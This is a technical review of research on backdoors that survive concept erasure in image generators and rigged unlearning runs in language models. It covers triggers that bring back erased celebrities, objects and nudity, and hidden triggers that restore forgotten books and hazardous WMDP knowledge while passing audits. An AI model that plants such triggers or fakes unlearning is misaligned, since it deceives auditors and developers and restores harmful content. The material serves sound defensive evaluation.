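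RECE next looks for an input that still gives e1. The edited matrix turns an input a·e1 + b·e2 + d·e3 into b·e1 + (a + d)·e3, which equals e1 if b = 1 and a = −d. Many inputs satisfy this, and the penalty on length picks the shortest, which is the trigger e2 itself (shrunk very slightly by the penalty). A second edit then sends it to e3, which removes the backdoor although the trigger was never specified.

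In a clean model the same search finds nothing, because after the UCE edit no input leads to e1. But the version of UCE that Gong and colleagues use has an extra term that keeps the new matrix close to the old one, and this leaves a little of the target behind. If that term has a weight of 0.1 in the toy model, the input e1 gives (e3 + 0.1·e1)/1.1, and the input 11·e1 − 10·e3 recovers e1 exactly. This may partly explain why their search could revive nudity in an unpoisoned model.

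### Why the same search can miss a tie across the whole network

Suppose an attacker instead plants the tie between trigger and target in a second layer after the matrix. The first matrix is again the identity, and the second layer turns e2 into e1 and leaves e1 and e3 unchanged. UCE edits the first matrix so that e1 becomes e3. RECE then searches for an input that makes the first matrix output e1. It finds nothing, just as in a clean model, because the first matrix outputs e2 for the trigger. The second layer then turns e2 into e1, and the target appears.

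The full-network variant resembles this case because its training compares only final predictions. The trigger's keys and values don't need to resemble the target's, as long as later layers compensate. Braun and colleagues' object tests are consistent with this explanation. After RECE, the cross-attention variant produced the target 6.3% of the time, below the 10% they count as chance, while the full-network variant produced it 94.4% of the time.

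A search that uses the whole network's prediction should do better, and Receler's did, with 34.9% for the full-network variant. AdvUnlearn's search also goes beyond the keys and values, but its figure was 61.6%. This may be partly because Braun and colleagues used a faster, approximate version of the search, which cut a run from 30 hours to 7. They didn't trace which layers carried the tie, so the two-layer account is plausible but unconfirmed in a real model.

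### Does depth explain which backdoors survive?

Braun and colleagues conclude that a backdoor is harder to erase when its changes are spread across more of the model's parameters. In their object tests, the full-network variant had the highest success rate, or was within a point of the highest, against four of the six erasure methods. It also persisted best on a later version of Stable Diffusion and on FLUX, a newer model with a different architecture.

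Two of the six methods, Receler and AdvUnlearn, are exceptions to this pattern. Against Receler, the data variant did slightly better than the full-network variant on objects and about twice as well on celebrities. Against AdvUnlearn, the text-encoder variant was the strongest in the object tests, at 82.8%, although it is the shallowest of the three weight-based variants. The full-network backdoor also became less persistent against Receler when it was trained beyond a certain point. Braun and colleagues suggest that this is because Receler's search detects a strong tie more easily.

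The comparison is also confounded, because the variants differ in training objective and amount of training as well as in the layers they change. Isolating the effect of depth would require planting the same tie with the same objective in a few layers and then in many. Braun and colleagues' further experiments removed parts of the objective but did not restrict the layers. The full-network objective lets training place the tie in whichever layers work, and this freedom may therefore matter more than depth.

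### Does a backdoor do best when the erasure edits the same component?

Braun and colleagues also suggest that a backdoor is more likely to survive when it changes the same part of the model as the erasure does. Two results support this. The text-encoder variant stayed near chance against the five methods that edit or extend the denoising network, but reached 82.8% against AdvUnlearn, which edits the text encoder. The cross-attention variant reached 92% against UCE, which edits cross-attention.

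But RECE edits the same matrices as UCE and almost eliminated the cross-attention variant. Against MACE, which also edits cross-attention, that variant succeeded 74.4% of the time on objects but less than 5% of the time on celebrities. A shared component also isn't necessary for a backdoor to survive, since the full-network variant did slightly better against UCE than the cross-attention variant.

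The order of the components explains more of these results. If the text encoder turns the trigger into the target's vectors, every later component treats the two alike, so when UCE redirects the target's vectors to the anchor, it redirects the trigger too. Braun and colleagues give this as the reason the text-encoder variant fails against most methods. A link between the trigger and the target that is made at the same point as the edit, or after it, can bypass the route that the erasure blocked. It can survive unless the method searches for it, as RECE does in the key and value matrices.

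The order in which a prompt passes through the model's components doesn't explain every result. AdvUnlearn edits the first component that a prompt reaches, so every backdoor link in the denoising network should survive it. But the data variant survived only weakly on objects and disappeared almost completely on celebrities. The large difference between MACE's results on objects and on celebrities is also unexplained.

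A developer who downloads a model of uncertain origin doesn't know where a backdoor might be, so can't pick one method that is sure to remove it. UCE is fast and does little damage to other content, but it can miss a backdoor in cross-attention or any later part of the model. RECE closes one of those gaps but does a lot of damage to similar concepts. AdvUnlearn preserves other content best but is the most exposed to a tampered text encoder. If the model uses a standard encoder, the developer could replace it with a trusted copy before the erasure. Receler had the lowest worst-case result in the object tests, but after it was used to erase a celebrity, the classifier recognised only about two thirds of the pictures of other celebrities. Developers have fewer options on other models. Braun and colleagues couldn't get MACE, Receler or AdvUnlearn to work on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and on FLUX they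 tried only ESD and UCE, the easiest to adapt.

### Newer methods that work on images and generation paths

Several recent methods focus less on prompts and more on the path from noise to image. GEM is for models such as FLUX, which learn the direction to move from noise towards an image. It combines an attracting and a repelling signal, both from the original model, in a single objective for that direction. EraseFlow treats erasure as moving probability along the generation paths. Braun and colleagues describe both methods but did not test their backdoors against either, although four of the five researchers also worked on GEM.

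STEREO is closer to the older search methods. It alternates between searching for an artificial word that brings the target back and erasing what it has found. Lu and colleagues' tests of erased models showed that it resists searches well. Xiang and colleagues confirm this for Van Gogh's style, where six attacks based on prompts or word vectors succeeded at most 4% of the time, but their text-free attack succeeded 46% of the time. STEREO wasn't among the six methods that Braun and colleagues tested with planted triggers, and Xiang and colleagues' attacks all start from an unpoisoned model.

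VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues' own method, trains on pairs of pictures. One picture shows the target, and the other is an edited copy without it. For a celebrity, the copy has a different face with the same pose and lighting. Training adds noise n to the first picture and teaches the model to denoise it into the second. If z is the compressed first picture and z′ the compressed second one, the noisy version is

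z_t = α_t z + σ_t n

where α_t and σ_t set the amounts of picture and noise at step t. A model that predicts the noise ε implies that the clean picture is (z_t − σ_t ε)/α_t. Setting this equal to z′ and solving for ε gives the prediction the model should learn:

ε = (z_t − α_t z′) / σ_t

VisualErase trains the model to make this prediction both with the picture's original prompt and with an empty one. The empty prompt matters because it changes what the model does with a half-finished picture of the target even when no words guide it. A retain term keeps the model's behaviour on the edited copies close to the original's.

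With VisualErase, all seven attacks on Van Gogh's style failed every time, including the text-free one, and picture quality fell only slightly. The highest attack success rates were 8% for a celebrity and 0.1% for nudity. The style results were the best of any method in the comparison, and they suggest that VisualErase does more than block the link between a name and a concept.

However, none of the seven attacks used a planted trigger. VisualErase trains with each picture's own prompt and with an empty prompt, but not with a trigger. It might still work against a trigger that leads the model through the same half-finished pictures as those prompts, since the training changes how the model continues from them. But it learned from only 100 source pictures for Van Gogh, 50 for the celebrity and 109 for nudity. Braun and colleagues warn that image-based safety methods depend on which generation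 paths their training covers, and that a backdoor might reach the target by a path the training missed. They leave testing this to future work.

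## How much erased content a planted trigger brings back

In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, Braun and colleagues found that the full-network variant brought back an erased celebrity in 57% of images and an erased object in 72%, averaged over six erasure methods. When the target was nudity, it increased the number of exposed body parts about sevenfold. Results varied widely between erasure methods, with the trigger producing the celebrity in 82% of images after one method and 19% after another.

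Across all their experiments, the researchers poisoned hundreds of models, ran thousands of erasures and generated more than a million images.

### Celebrities

Braun and colleagues erased ten celebrities, one at a time. For each, they generated 250 images with the trigger, so every figure in the table comes from about 2,500 images. They then used a face classifier to identify the person in each image. It chooses among 2,300 famous people, so it rarely picks the right one by chance. It never recognised the target in images made by giving the trigger to an erased model with no backdoor.

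The table shows the attack success rate in percent. A few entries are rounded to an upper limit.

| Erasure | Data variant | Text-encoder variant | Cross-attention variant | Full-network variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 85.7 | 90.0 | 74.0 | 91.8 |
| UCE | 37.8 | under 1 | 68.9 | 82.5 |
| ESD | 20.8 | under 1 | 15.6 | 55.0 |
| MACE | 43.7 | under 10 | under 5 | 49.2 |
| RECE | 80.2 | under 1 | under 1 | 79.7 |
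| Receler | 36.3 | under 1 | under 1 | 19.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.3 | 44.1 | 7.7 | 57.1 |

No trigger worked every time even before the erasure, so the first row is the baseline for judging how much each method removed. The full-network variant started at 91.8%. UCE removed only about a tenth of its effect and Receler about four fifths, but someone who knew the trigger could still get the celebrity from Receler's model in roughly one image out of five.

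The trigger often produced the celebrity's likeness at a much higher rate than the celebrity's name did. In the model with the full-network backdoor, after RECE, the trigger produced a recognisable likeness in 79.7% of images and the name in 8.8%.

The text-encoder variant was among the strongest before erasure but nearly useless after five of the six erasure methods. A trigger's strength in the uploaded model therefore doesn't reliably predict whether it will survive.

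### Objects and the 10% floor

The object targets came from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and ships. Braun and colleagues generated 100 trigger images per target. The last column of the next table shows how often a clean erased model still produced the object when the prompt named it.

| Erasure | Data variant | Text-encoder variant | Cross-attention variant | Full-network variant | Clean erased model, target named |
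|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83.8 | 9.8 | 92.0 | 94.2 | 19.0 |
| ESD | 47.7 | 8.5 | 38.0 | 70.8 | 14.8 |
| MACE | 64.5 | 13.0 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 15.1 |
| RECE | 92.7 | 12.1 | 6.3 | 94.4 | 10.9 |
| Receler | 39.1 | 11.9 | 11.7 | 34.9 | 14.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 28.4 | 82.8 | 44.1 | 61.6 | 28.5 |

The full-network results average 71.6%, but part of that is chance, since the classifier must choose one of ten classes. Suppose a share p of the images really shows the target and the classifier spreads the others evenly over the classes. Then

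attack success rate = p + (1 − p)/10

and so

p = (attack success rate − 0.1)/0.9

The correction changes a strong attack's result only slightly but removes most of a weak one's. An average of 71.6% corresponds to about 68% of images containing the object, Receler's 34.9% to about 28%, and the text-encoder variant's 11.9% against Receler to only 2%.

The paper lists exactly 10.00% for the trigger on every clean model, which looks more like the theoretical level of chance than a separate measurement. The failed attacks still support that figure, since the text-encoder variant scored between 8.5% and 13.0% against the five methods that leave the text encoder unchanged.

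AdvUnlearn left the object in 28.5% of images when the prompt simply named it, so a trigger helps an attacker only if it exceeds that rate. The data variant's trigger gave no advantage at 28.4%, but the full-network trigger did at 61.6%.

The paper's introduction reports that the attacks got past object erasure 65% of the time on average, but doesn't specify which variants that covers. It probably covers the full-network and data variants, which together average 65.5%. All four variants average about 50%.

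### Explicit content

Because nudity has no single name that a trigger could replace, Braun and colleagues put the trigger in front of 931 prompts labelled "sexual" from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. A detector called NudeNet counted the exposed body parts in the resulting images. One image can contain several, so a count of 819 doesn't mean 819 explicit images.

The percentages in the table compare each count with the clean erased model in the same row.

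| Erasure | Clean erased model | Data variant | Text-encoder variant | Cross-attention variant | Full-network variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 83 | 262 (+215.7%) | 137 (+65.1%) | 484 (+483.1%) | 897 (+980.7%) |
| ESD | 197 | 126 (−36.0%) | 218 (+10.7%) | 765 (+288.3%) | 820 (+316.2%) |
| MACE | 45 | 54 (+20.0%) | 107 (+137.8%) | 43 (−4.4%) | 315 (+600.0%) |
| RECE | 52 | 333 (+540.4%) | 92 (+76.9%) | 52 (0.0%) | 819 (+1475.0%) |
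| Receler | 34 | 156 (+358.8%) | 7 (−79.4%) | 29 (−14.7%) | 131 (+285.3%) |
| AdvUnlearn | 18 | 2 (−88.9%) | 63 (+250.0%) | 38 (+111.1%) | 38 (+111.1%) |
| Average | 72 | 156 (+117.5%) | 104 (+45.5%) | 235 (+228.9%) | 503 (+604.0%) |

For RECE, the number of exposed body parts rises from 52 to 819, an increase of 1,475%. The new count is 15.75 times the original, which is rounded to "16 times" in the paper's abstract.

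The same attack raised ESD's count by only 316%, but the final count was 820, so someone with the trigger would get the same amount of nudity from either model. RECE's percentage increase is larger because its clean erased model started with a much lower count, which is an advantage if nobody has poisoned the model.

Percentages can also exaggerate small changes. The text-encoder variant raised AdvUnlearn's count by 250%, or 45 body parts, and UCE's by only 65%, although that was a larger increase of 54. Counts are the better starting point for a developer estimating how much explicit material users could obtain, and percentages help show how much of the erasure's effect the trigger undid.

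The "7 times" figure is the rise in the average number of exposed body parts from 72 to 503. UCE, ESD and RECE produced 84% of the body parts counted after the attack, so the average describes those three better than it describes the others. AdvUnlearn's count rose only from 18 to 38. Even with a full-network backdoor and the trigger in the prompt, it produced fewer exposed body parts than four of the six clean erased models did without any attack.

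Some attacks had no effect or had the opposite of the intended effect. In five of the 24 combinations, none of which involved the full-network variant, the poisoned model produced fewer exposed body parts with the trigger than the clean erased model did.

### The missing comparisons

The table doesn't show how much nudity the model produced before erasure. The first version of the paper gives a count of 505 for the original model on 931 prompts from the same benchmark, but this is only a rough guide because most of the counts for clean erased models changed between the two versions. If it is about right, erasure left between 4% and 39% of the original nudity, and the full-network trigger brought the average back to its original level.

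Three of the full-network counts are well above 505, so the trigger did more than undo the erasure. Many of the benchmark's prompts don't explicitly ask for nudity, and a working trigger adds that request. In the first version, the text-encoder variant raised the count to up to 2,435 without any erasure. A fairer comparison would add the target's own words to the start of every prompt and give those prompts to the original model.

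Another missing comparison concerns the trigger itself. Adding any text to a prompt changes the picture, with or without a backdoor. To isolate the backdoor, a tester needs four counts: the clean erased model and the poisoned erased model, each with and without the trigger. The backdoor's own contribution is

(poisoned with trigger − poisoned without) − (clean with trigger − clean without)

The first version reports three of the four. For the full-network variant and UCE, they are:

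| Model after UCE | Prompts without the trigger | Prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 108 | Not reported |
| Poisoned | 137 | 526 |

The first bracket is 526 − 137 = 389. The second is unknown and may not be zero, because the trigger in this test was a made-up person's name, which can put a person into a picture that would otherwise contain none. To explain the whole effect, though, the name would have to add 389 exposed body parts to a clean model's images, which is hard to believe.

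The final table has only two of the four counts, 83 for the clean erased model and 897 for the poisoned one with the trigger. Its caption doesn't mention adding the trigger to prompts for the clean models. The difference of 814 may therefore include a general shift towards nudity from the poisoning, as well as any effect of the extra text. There was such a shift in the first version, where the full-network model, before any erasure, produced 619 exposed body parts without the trigger, compared with the original model's 505.

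The failed attacks partly make up for the missing control. With the trigger, the cross-attention variant produced 52 exposed body parts after RECE, the same as the clean erased model, and the text-encoder variant produced 7 after Receler. If all the variants used the same trigger, as they did in the object tests, the extra text alone can't be producing hundreds of body parts. The missing control matters more for small changes, such as the data variant's rise from 45 to 54 under MACE, which the wording could easily have caused.

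### Poisoning the training data alone

After RECE, the data variant produced the erased celebrity in 80.2% of images and the erased object in 92.7%. When nudity was the erased concept, the variant raised the number of exposed body parts from 52 to 333.

The data variant worked best against RECE each time. Over all six methods, it averaged 36.5% for celebrities and 59.4% for objects. AdvUnlearn stopped it in all three settings. The trigger recovered almost no celebrities, brought back objects no better than naming them did, and produced only two exposed body parts. AdvUnlearn is therefore a good choice against poisoned captions if the developer can trust the text encoder.

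This backdoor was also the easiest to notice. Before any erasure, it lowered the share of other celebrities that the classifier recognised from 91.6% to 77.0%, while the three variants that edit the weights directly lowered it by at most a few points. Braun and colleagues attribute the drop to too few pictures of people in the training data and suggest that a better mixture would help. An attacker who poisons the web can't choose the rest of the developer's data, but that data might contain enough pictures of people anyway.

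The researchers planted this backdoor by continuing to train a finished model on partly poisoned data, so the experiment is closer to updating an existing model with newly scraped images than to training one from scratch.

### Several triggers in one model

An attacker could plant several triggers in case the erasure removes one. Braun and colleagues used the full-network method to tie three random strings to the same celebrity, without increasing the total amount of training. All three still worked to some degree after every erasure, with success rates from 16% after ESD to 87% after RECE.

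Receler did worse against three triggers than against one. The three strings brought back the erased content in 39% to 54% of images, compared with 19% for the single trigger. Each string had received less training, which seems to help a trigger survive Receler. Receler's low figure in the main test may therefore be partly luck, since an attacker who stopped training sooner might have done better.

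However, spare triggers made the attack easier to detect. A prompt that simply named the celebrity produced their likeness in 39% of images after MACE and 44% after RECE, so anyone who checked would have seen that the erasure had failed.

Another test put five triggers in one model, each tied to a different celebrity. Two barely worked even before the erasure. The other three started at about 87% and fell to 50% to 61% after UCE. MACE cut the first of these three to 0.4% and the third to 5.2%, but the second only to 30.0%. Braun and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. A developer who tested MACE only on the trigger that fell to 0.4% would have concluded that it was a reliable defence.

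### What resistance costs

Receler was the most resistant method in the main celebrity test and also did the most damage to images of other celebrities. Among the other methods, greater resistance doesn't consistently come with more damage. The last two columns of the table show how often the classifier recognised other celebrities in images from clean models after one person or five people had been erased. The original model scored 91.6%.

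| Method | Full-network trigger, one celebrity erased | Other celebrities, one erased | Other celebrities, five erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.5 | 91.4 | 90.0 |
| ESD | 55.0 | 83.9 | 76.8 |
| MACE | 49.2 | 91.3 | 90.4 |
| RECE | 79.7 | 70.9 | 20.0 |
| Receler | 19.0 | 67.4 | 16.4 |
| AdvUnlearn | 57.1 | 91.7 | 33.6 |

When RECE erased one celebrity, it did nearly as much damage as Receler but resisted the trigger only slightly better than UCE. MACE preserved other celebrities as well as UCE did and cut the trigger's success by two fifths. On these figures, MACE is a better choice than RECE for a developer who needs to remove one person and keep the rest.

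MACE isn't a safe choice for erasing objects. The full-network trigger succeeded 73.5% of the time against MACE and 34.9% against Receler, although the two methods did almost the same damage. A method's ranking in one setting doesn't reliably carry over to another.

When five people had to be removed, the methods that search for remaining ways to generate erased content became almost unusable. After RECE or Receler, the classifier recognised no more than a fifth of the other celebrities, and AdvUnlearn lost the advantage it had when removing one person. Yet the three working triggers still succeeded in 50% to 57% of images after RECE, 16% to 18% after Receler and 19% to 24% after AdvUnlearn. Gentler settings would preserve more of the model, but Braun and colleagues expect them to leave more of the backdoor too.

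The explicit-content table has no column for side effects, so it doesn't show what AdvUnlearn's low counts cost.

### Stable Diffusion 2.1 and FLUX

Most of these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Braun and colleagues chose it because researchers had developed most erasure methods on it and because it takes little compute to run. They repeated the celebrity tests on version 2.1 with the three erasure methods that worked on that version. The full-network trigger was more effective against all three than it had been on version 1.4.

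| Erasure | Full-network trigger, version 1.4 | Full-network trigger, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 82.5 | 86.8 |
| ESD | 55.0 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 79.7 | 91.2 |

The other variants mostly behaved as they had on version 1.4. The text-encoder variant succeeded at most 0.8% of the time. The cross-attention variant reached 61.3% against UCE and failed against RECE, while the data variant reached 75.1% against RECE but only 15.6% against UCE. The weaknesses of particular erasure methods therefore appear in both releases, though the two releases are closely related.

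FLUX is a better test of generality because it uses a transformer instead of a U-Net. The researchers tested it on explicit content, using the three variants that edit weights and two erasure methods.

| Erasure on FLUX | Clean erased model | Text-encoder variant | Cross-attention variant | Full-network variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 275 | 287 (+4.4%) | 377 (+37.1%) | 761 (+176.7%) |
| UCE | 245 | 252 (+2.9%) | 354 (+44.5%) | 702 (+186.5%) |

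The percentage increases for the full-network variant are much smaller than the 316% and 981% for the same methods on version 1.4. But the clean erased FLUX models started with more nudity, so the same rise in the count gives a smaller percentage. The final counts, 761 and 702, aren't far below the 820 and 897 on version 1.4.

The high starting counts mean that a user could get a fair amount of nudity from the erased FLUX models without any trigger, so the backdoor defeated erasures that were already weak. Braun and colleagues describe erasure for this kind of model as comparatively immature and call their own test preliminary. We can't tell from this test how well the backdoor would work against a strong erasure on FLUX, or whether poisoned captions would work on FLUX at all.

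### How the figures changed between versions

The first version of the paper appeared in April 2025 and called the attack Toxic Erasure. It covered five erasure methods and the three variants that edit weights. For celebrities, Braun and colleagues reported success of up to 82% and an average of 57% for the full-network variant, and both figures are the same in the final version. For explicit content, the maximum rose from 9 times to 16 times in the final version, and the average rose from 2.9 times to 7 times.

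Part of the rise comes from a different baseline. The first version compared each poisoned model with itself, with and without the trigger, while the final version compares it with a clean erased model. Measuring the first version's counts against clean erased models raises its average for the full-network variant from 2.9 to about 3.6 times and its largest increase from 9 to about 11 times, which still leaves a large gap between its figures and the final version's.

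The rest comes from higher counts.

| Erasure | Clean erased model, first version | Clean erased model, final version | Full-network trigger, first version | Full-network trigger, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 108 | 83 | 526 | 897 |
| ESD | 76 | 197 | 151 | 820 |
| MACE | 45 | 45 | 156 | 315 |
| RECE | 65 | 52 | 346 | 819 |
| Receler | 45 | 34 | 103 | 131 |

ESD's clean count more than doubled, which suggests that erasure was weaker in the final version, perhaps because of different settings or the other form of ESD. That would help explain why its trigger count rose so much, but not why MACE's trigger count doubled while its clean count stayed at 45.

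A better trigger doesn't seem to be the reason either. The first version used the made-up name for explicit content because it worked best. With a random string, the full-network variant's average increase was only about 1.4 times. The final version uses a random string as its representative trigger, and if it did so for explicit content too, the change should have lowered the counts. Instead, the attack may have become stronger. In the first version, the researchers had weakened it for nudity because it was pushing the whole model towards explicit images.

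The ranking of the variants also changed. In the first version, the cross-attention variant had a higher average count of exposed body parts than the full-network variant, and the "9 times" figure came from the 1,218 it produced after UCE. In the final version, it produced 484 after UCE, and the full-network variant's average is more than twice as high as its own. The full-network variant's lead on explicit content therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set up the attack and the erasure. Its lead on celebrities looks more secure, because the headline figures there didn't change.

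### Limits of the evidence

All these numbers come from one research group, and no other group seems to have published a replication. The group invented the full-network variant and also adjusted the erasures it attacked. In the first version, for example, it ran Receler for less time than recommended, which may have helped the triggers survive.

The number of images makes the results look more precise than they are. With 2,500 independent images, a success rate of 19% would have a standard error of

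√(0.19 × 0.81 / 2,500) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 percentage points. But the images aren't independent, because they come from only ten targets, and all 250 for one celebrity share the same poisoned model and the same erasure. The main tables give averages without the spread between targets. MACE's uneven results with five triggers suggest that the spread can be wide, so a difference of a few points between two methods means little. The gap between UCE's 82.5% and Receler's 19.0% is too large for this to matter much.

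Software also did all the scoring. A face classifier can accept a likeness that a person would find unconvincing, and the nudity counts depend on the detector's confidence threshold for recording a body part. Such errors probably affect poisoned and clean models similarly, so they are more likely to distort the absolute scores than the comparisons between them.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) adds to the evidence that erased concepts can remain in a model. For example, an erased aeroplane did not appear with a simple prompt, but did appear with learned word vectors and with starting noise computed from a real picture. Nobody had planted a trigger in these models, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often one would work.

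## Language models: when the unlearning run itself is rigged

In the image experiments, an attacker planted the trigger and an honest developer then erased the target. In a study published in October 2025 and later revised, Shang and colleagues tested what happens when a dishonest language model provider does both in a single run. They rigged two common unlearning methods, NPO and RMU.

### How NPO and RMU unlearn text

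NPO stands for negative preference optimization. It adapts a way of training chatbots in which the model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO drops the preferred answers and treats the answers in the forget set as rejected ones. For a question x with the answer y, write r for the answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one:

r = P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x)

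The forget loss is the average of

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · log r) = (2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

where σ is the sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. The loss shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes less likely. Its slope with respect to log P_new is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which shows how hard each example pushes on the model. The slope is 1 at the start, when the two models are identical. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Plain gradient ascent keeps pushing with the same force however much the model has forgotten, which helps explain why it does so much damage. NPO eases off.

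RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works inside the model. Write h(x) for the numbers that a chosen layer produces when the model reads the text x. The developer picks a random direction u and a length c before training, then minimises two averages:

forget loss: ‖h_new(x) − c·u‖² for x in the forget set

retain loss: ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² for x in the retain set

The later layers then receive much the same meaningless vector for any text from the forget set, while other text passes through as before.

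The two methods have more in common than their formulas suggest. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, consider what happens to the loss ℓ on a correct answer when small random noise v, with variance μ, disturbs the layer's output:

average of ℓ(h + v) ≈ ℓ(h) + (μ/2) · trace(H)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of ℓ. If the loss curves upwards around h, the trace is positive and the noise makes the correct answer less likely, which is also NPO's aim. The derivation assumes that the noise is small and averages to zero. RMU's fixed vector needn't satisfy either condition, so the result is better read as explaining why the methods are similar than as proving them equivalent.

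### How much text the trigger recovers

Shang and colleagues test the rigged model on the forgotten material without the trigger to measure forgetting, and with the trigger to measure recovery. They measure general ability with general exams and questions about knowledge the model should keep. The attacker wants the forgetting and general ability scores to match those of an honest unlearning run, and the recovery score to match the original model's.

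The experiments used two benchmarks from the MUSE suite, one based on the Harry Potter books and the other on BBC news articles. Verbatim recall measures how closely the model reproduces the text word for word, and knowledge recall measures how well it answers questions about the content. Both are scored out of 100. The table gives the results for the books.

| Model | Verbatim recall, no trigger | Verbatim recall, trigger | Knowledge recall, no trigger | Knowledge recall, trigger | Recall of retained knowledge |
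|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.70 | 99.70 | 45.83 | 46.28 | 68.99 |
| Honest NPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 23.93 | 23.93 | 62.59 |
| Rigged NPO | 0.02 | 90.71 | 24.42 | 55.52 | 60.47 |
| Honest RMU | 6.19 | 6.21 | 18.70 | 18.70 | 53.37 |
| Rigged RMU | 10.87 | 67.33 | 27.48 | 44.83 | 53.91 |

After the rigged NPO run, the model recited almost nothing without the trigger and nearly everything with it. When asked which class Professor McGonagall taught, the model from the unrigged NPO run produced a string of punctuation marks. The rigged model answered "Gryffindor", which is wrong but plausible, and with the trigger it gave the correct answer, Transfiguration.

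The 90.71 figure is the highest of several results. Two other triggers restored verbatim recall to 57.24 and 79.52 with the same method, and a simpler version of the attack reached 70.60 with the original trigger. Even the lowest of these would be a serious failure for a publisher who had asked for the books' removal.

With the trigger, the rigged NPO model also answered questions about the books better than the original model had. Shang and colleagues don't explain this. The run trains the model on examples that contain the trigger, and this extra training may have helped.

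An auditor would find it hard to tell the rigged NPO model from an honest one. One MUSE score measures whether an outsider can tell that the books were in the training data, and its ideal value is zero. The rigged model looked better on it, scoring −7.94 against the honest model's −25.07. Rigged RMU was less well disguised, because it remembered more than honest RMU on both kinds of recall and scored −26.33 on the outsider test, compared with 0.82 for honest RMU. But an auditor would need an honest run on the same model to know that these results were worse than they should be.

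The attack was weaker on the news articles.

| Model | Verbatim recall, no trigger | Verbatim recall, trigger | Knowledge recall, no trigger | Knowledge recall, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 56.25 | 56.23 | 63.70 | 63.70 |
| Honest NPO | 25.27 | 25.57 | 56.58 | 56.58 |
| Rigged NPO | 0.82 | 40.69 | 51.76 | 58.94 |
| Honest RMU | 34.06 | 34.12 | 54.57 | 54.57 |
| Rigged RMU | 22.65 | 33.60 | 42.07 | 43.72 |

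With rigged NPO, the trigger still recovered much of the wording. With rigged RMU, it raised verbatim recall to 33.60, but the honest RMU model reached 34.06 without a trigger, so the backdoor gave its owner no more of the wording than honest unlearning would have left. Knowledge recall hardly changed in either case, partly because the honest runs didn't work well on these articles. Honest NPO lowered knowledge recall only from 63.70 to 56.58, which left little for a trigger to restore.

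### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A model that has unlearned the material perfectly should score about 25%, the same as guessing (*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, 2026). The table gives Shang and colleagues' accuracy figures in percent.

| Subject and model | Method | Before unlearning | Honest run | Rigged run, no trigger | Rigged run, trigger |
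|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 67.14 | 30.50 | 31.58 | 58.13 |
| Biology, Zephyr-7B | NPO | 67.14 | 22.80 | 29.07 | 38.65 |
| Biology, Qwen-2.5-14B | RMU | 80.54 | 29.39 | 34.57 | 69.78 |
| Biology, Qwen-2.5-14B | NPO | 80.54 | 39.43 | 42.44 | 62.74 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | RMU | 40.68 | 27.90 | 29.74 | 37.90 |
| Cybersecurity, Zephyr-7B | NPO | 40.68 | 30.11 | 27.63 | 31.91 |

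To see how much of the unlearning a trigger reversed, divide the accuracy it restored by the accuracy that the rigged run had removed. For biology with RMU on Zephyr-7B, that is

(58.13 − 31.58) / (67.14 − 31.58) ≈ 0.75

or three quarters. With NPO the share was only one quarter. The order of the two methods is the opposite of that on the Harry Potter books, so neither is safer in general.

The cybersecurity results say less. Zephyr-7B started only about 16 points above guessing, so there was little to remove or restore. Adding the trigger's text also raised the honest RMU model's accuracy from 27.90% to 31.55%, although that model had no backdoor. The rigged NPO model gained 4.28 points, hardly more. (The paper gives exactly 31.55% for the honest RMU model in biology too, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

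Rigging the run reduced general ability somewhat. On MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects, Zephyr-7B scored 58.48% before unlearning, 57.46% after unrigged RMU and 54.02% after rigged RMU. With NPO, it scored 48.01% after the unrigged run and 46.01% after the rigged one. A customer would probably attribute differences of this size to the unlearning itself.

### Attention sinks

Shang and colleagues link the recovery to a quirk of how language models read. A model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, a token collects information from itself and from the tokens before it. If A_ij is the share of its attention that token i gives to token j, and v_j is the vector of information that token j supplies, then token i receives

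A_i1 · v_1 + A_i2 · v_2 + … + A_ii · v_i

where the shares add up to 1. The first few tokens usually get far more than their meaning deserves, partly because almost every later token can see them. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. In an ordinary model their vectors tend to be short, so all this attention brings in little information.

Shang and colleagues found that, after a rigged unlearning run, the trigger drew much more attention than in the original model, and the vectors at the attention sinks had grown longer. The model also became more confident in its choice of next token when the trigger was present. They concluded that the sinks had become a channel for the trigger to influence the rest of the text.

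To test this, they zeroed all attention to the sinks in every layer of the rigged NPO model for the Harry Potter books, without changing the model's weights.

| Measurement | Normal attention | Sinks masked |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall, trigger | 90.71 | 0.14 |
| Verbatim recall, no trigger | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge recall, trigger | 55.52 | 40.77 |
| Knowledge recall, no trigger | 24.42 | 32.85 |
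| Recall of retained knowledge | 60.47 | 58.02 |

Masking the sink tokens stopped the trigger from making the model recite the books. Recall of retained knowledge fell by less than three points, so the mask can't simply have broken the model. Word-for-word recovery in this model therefore depends on attention to those few tokens.

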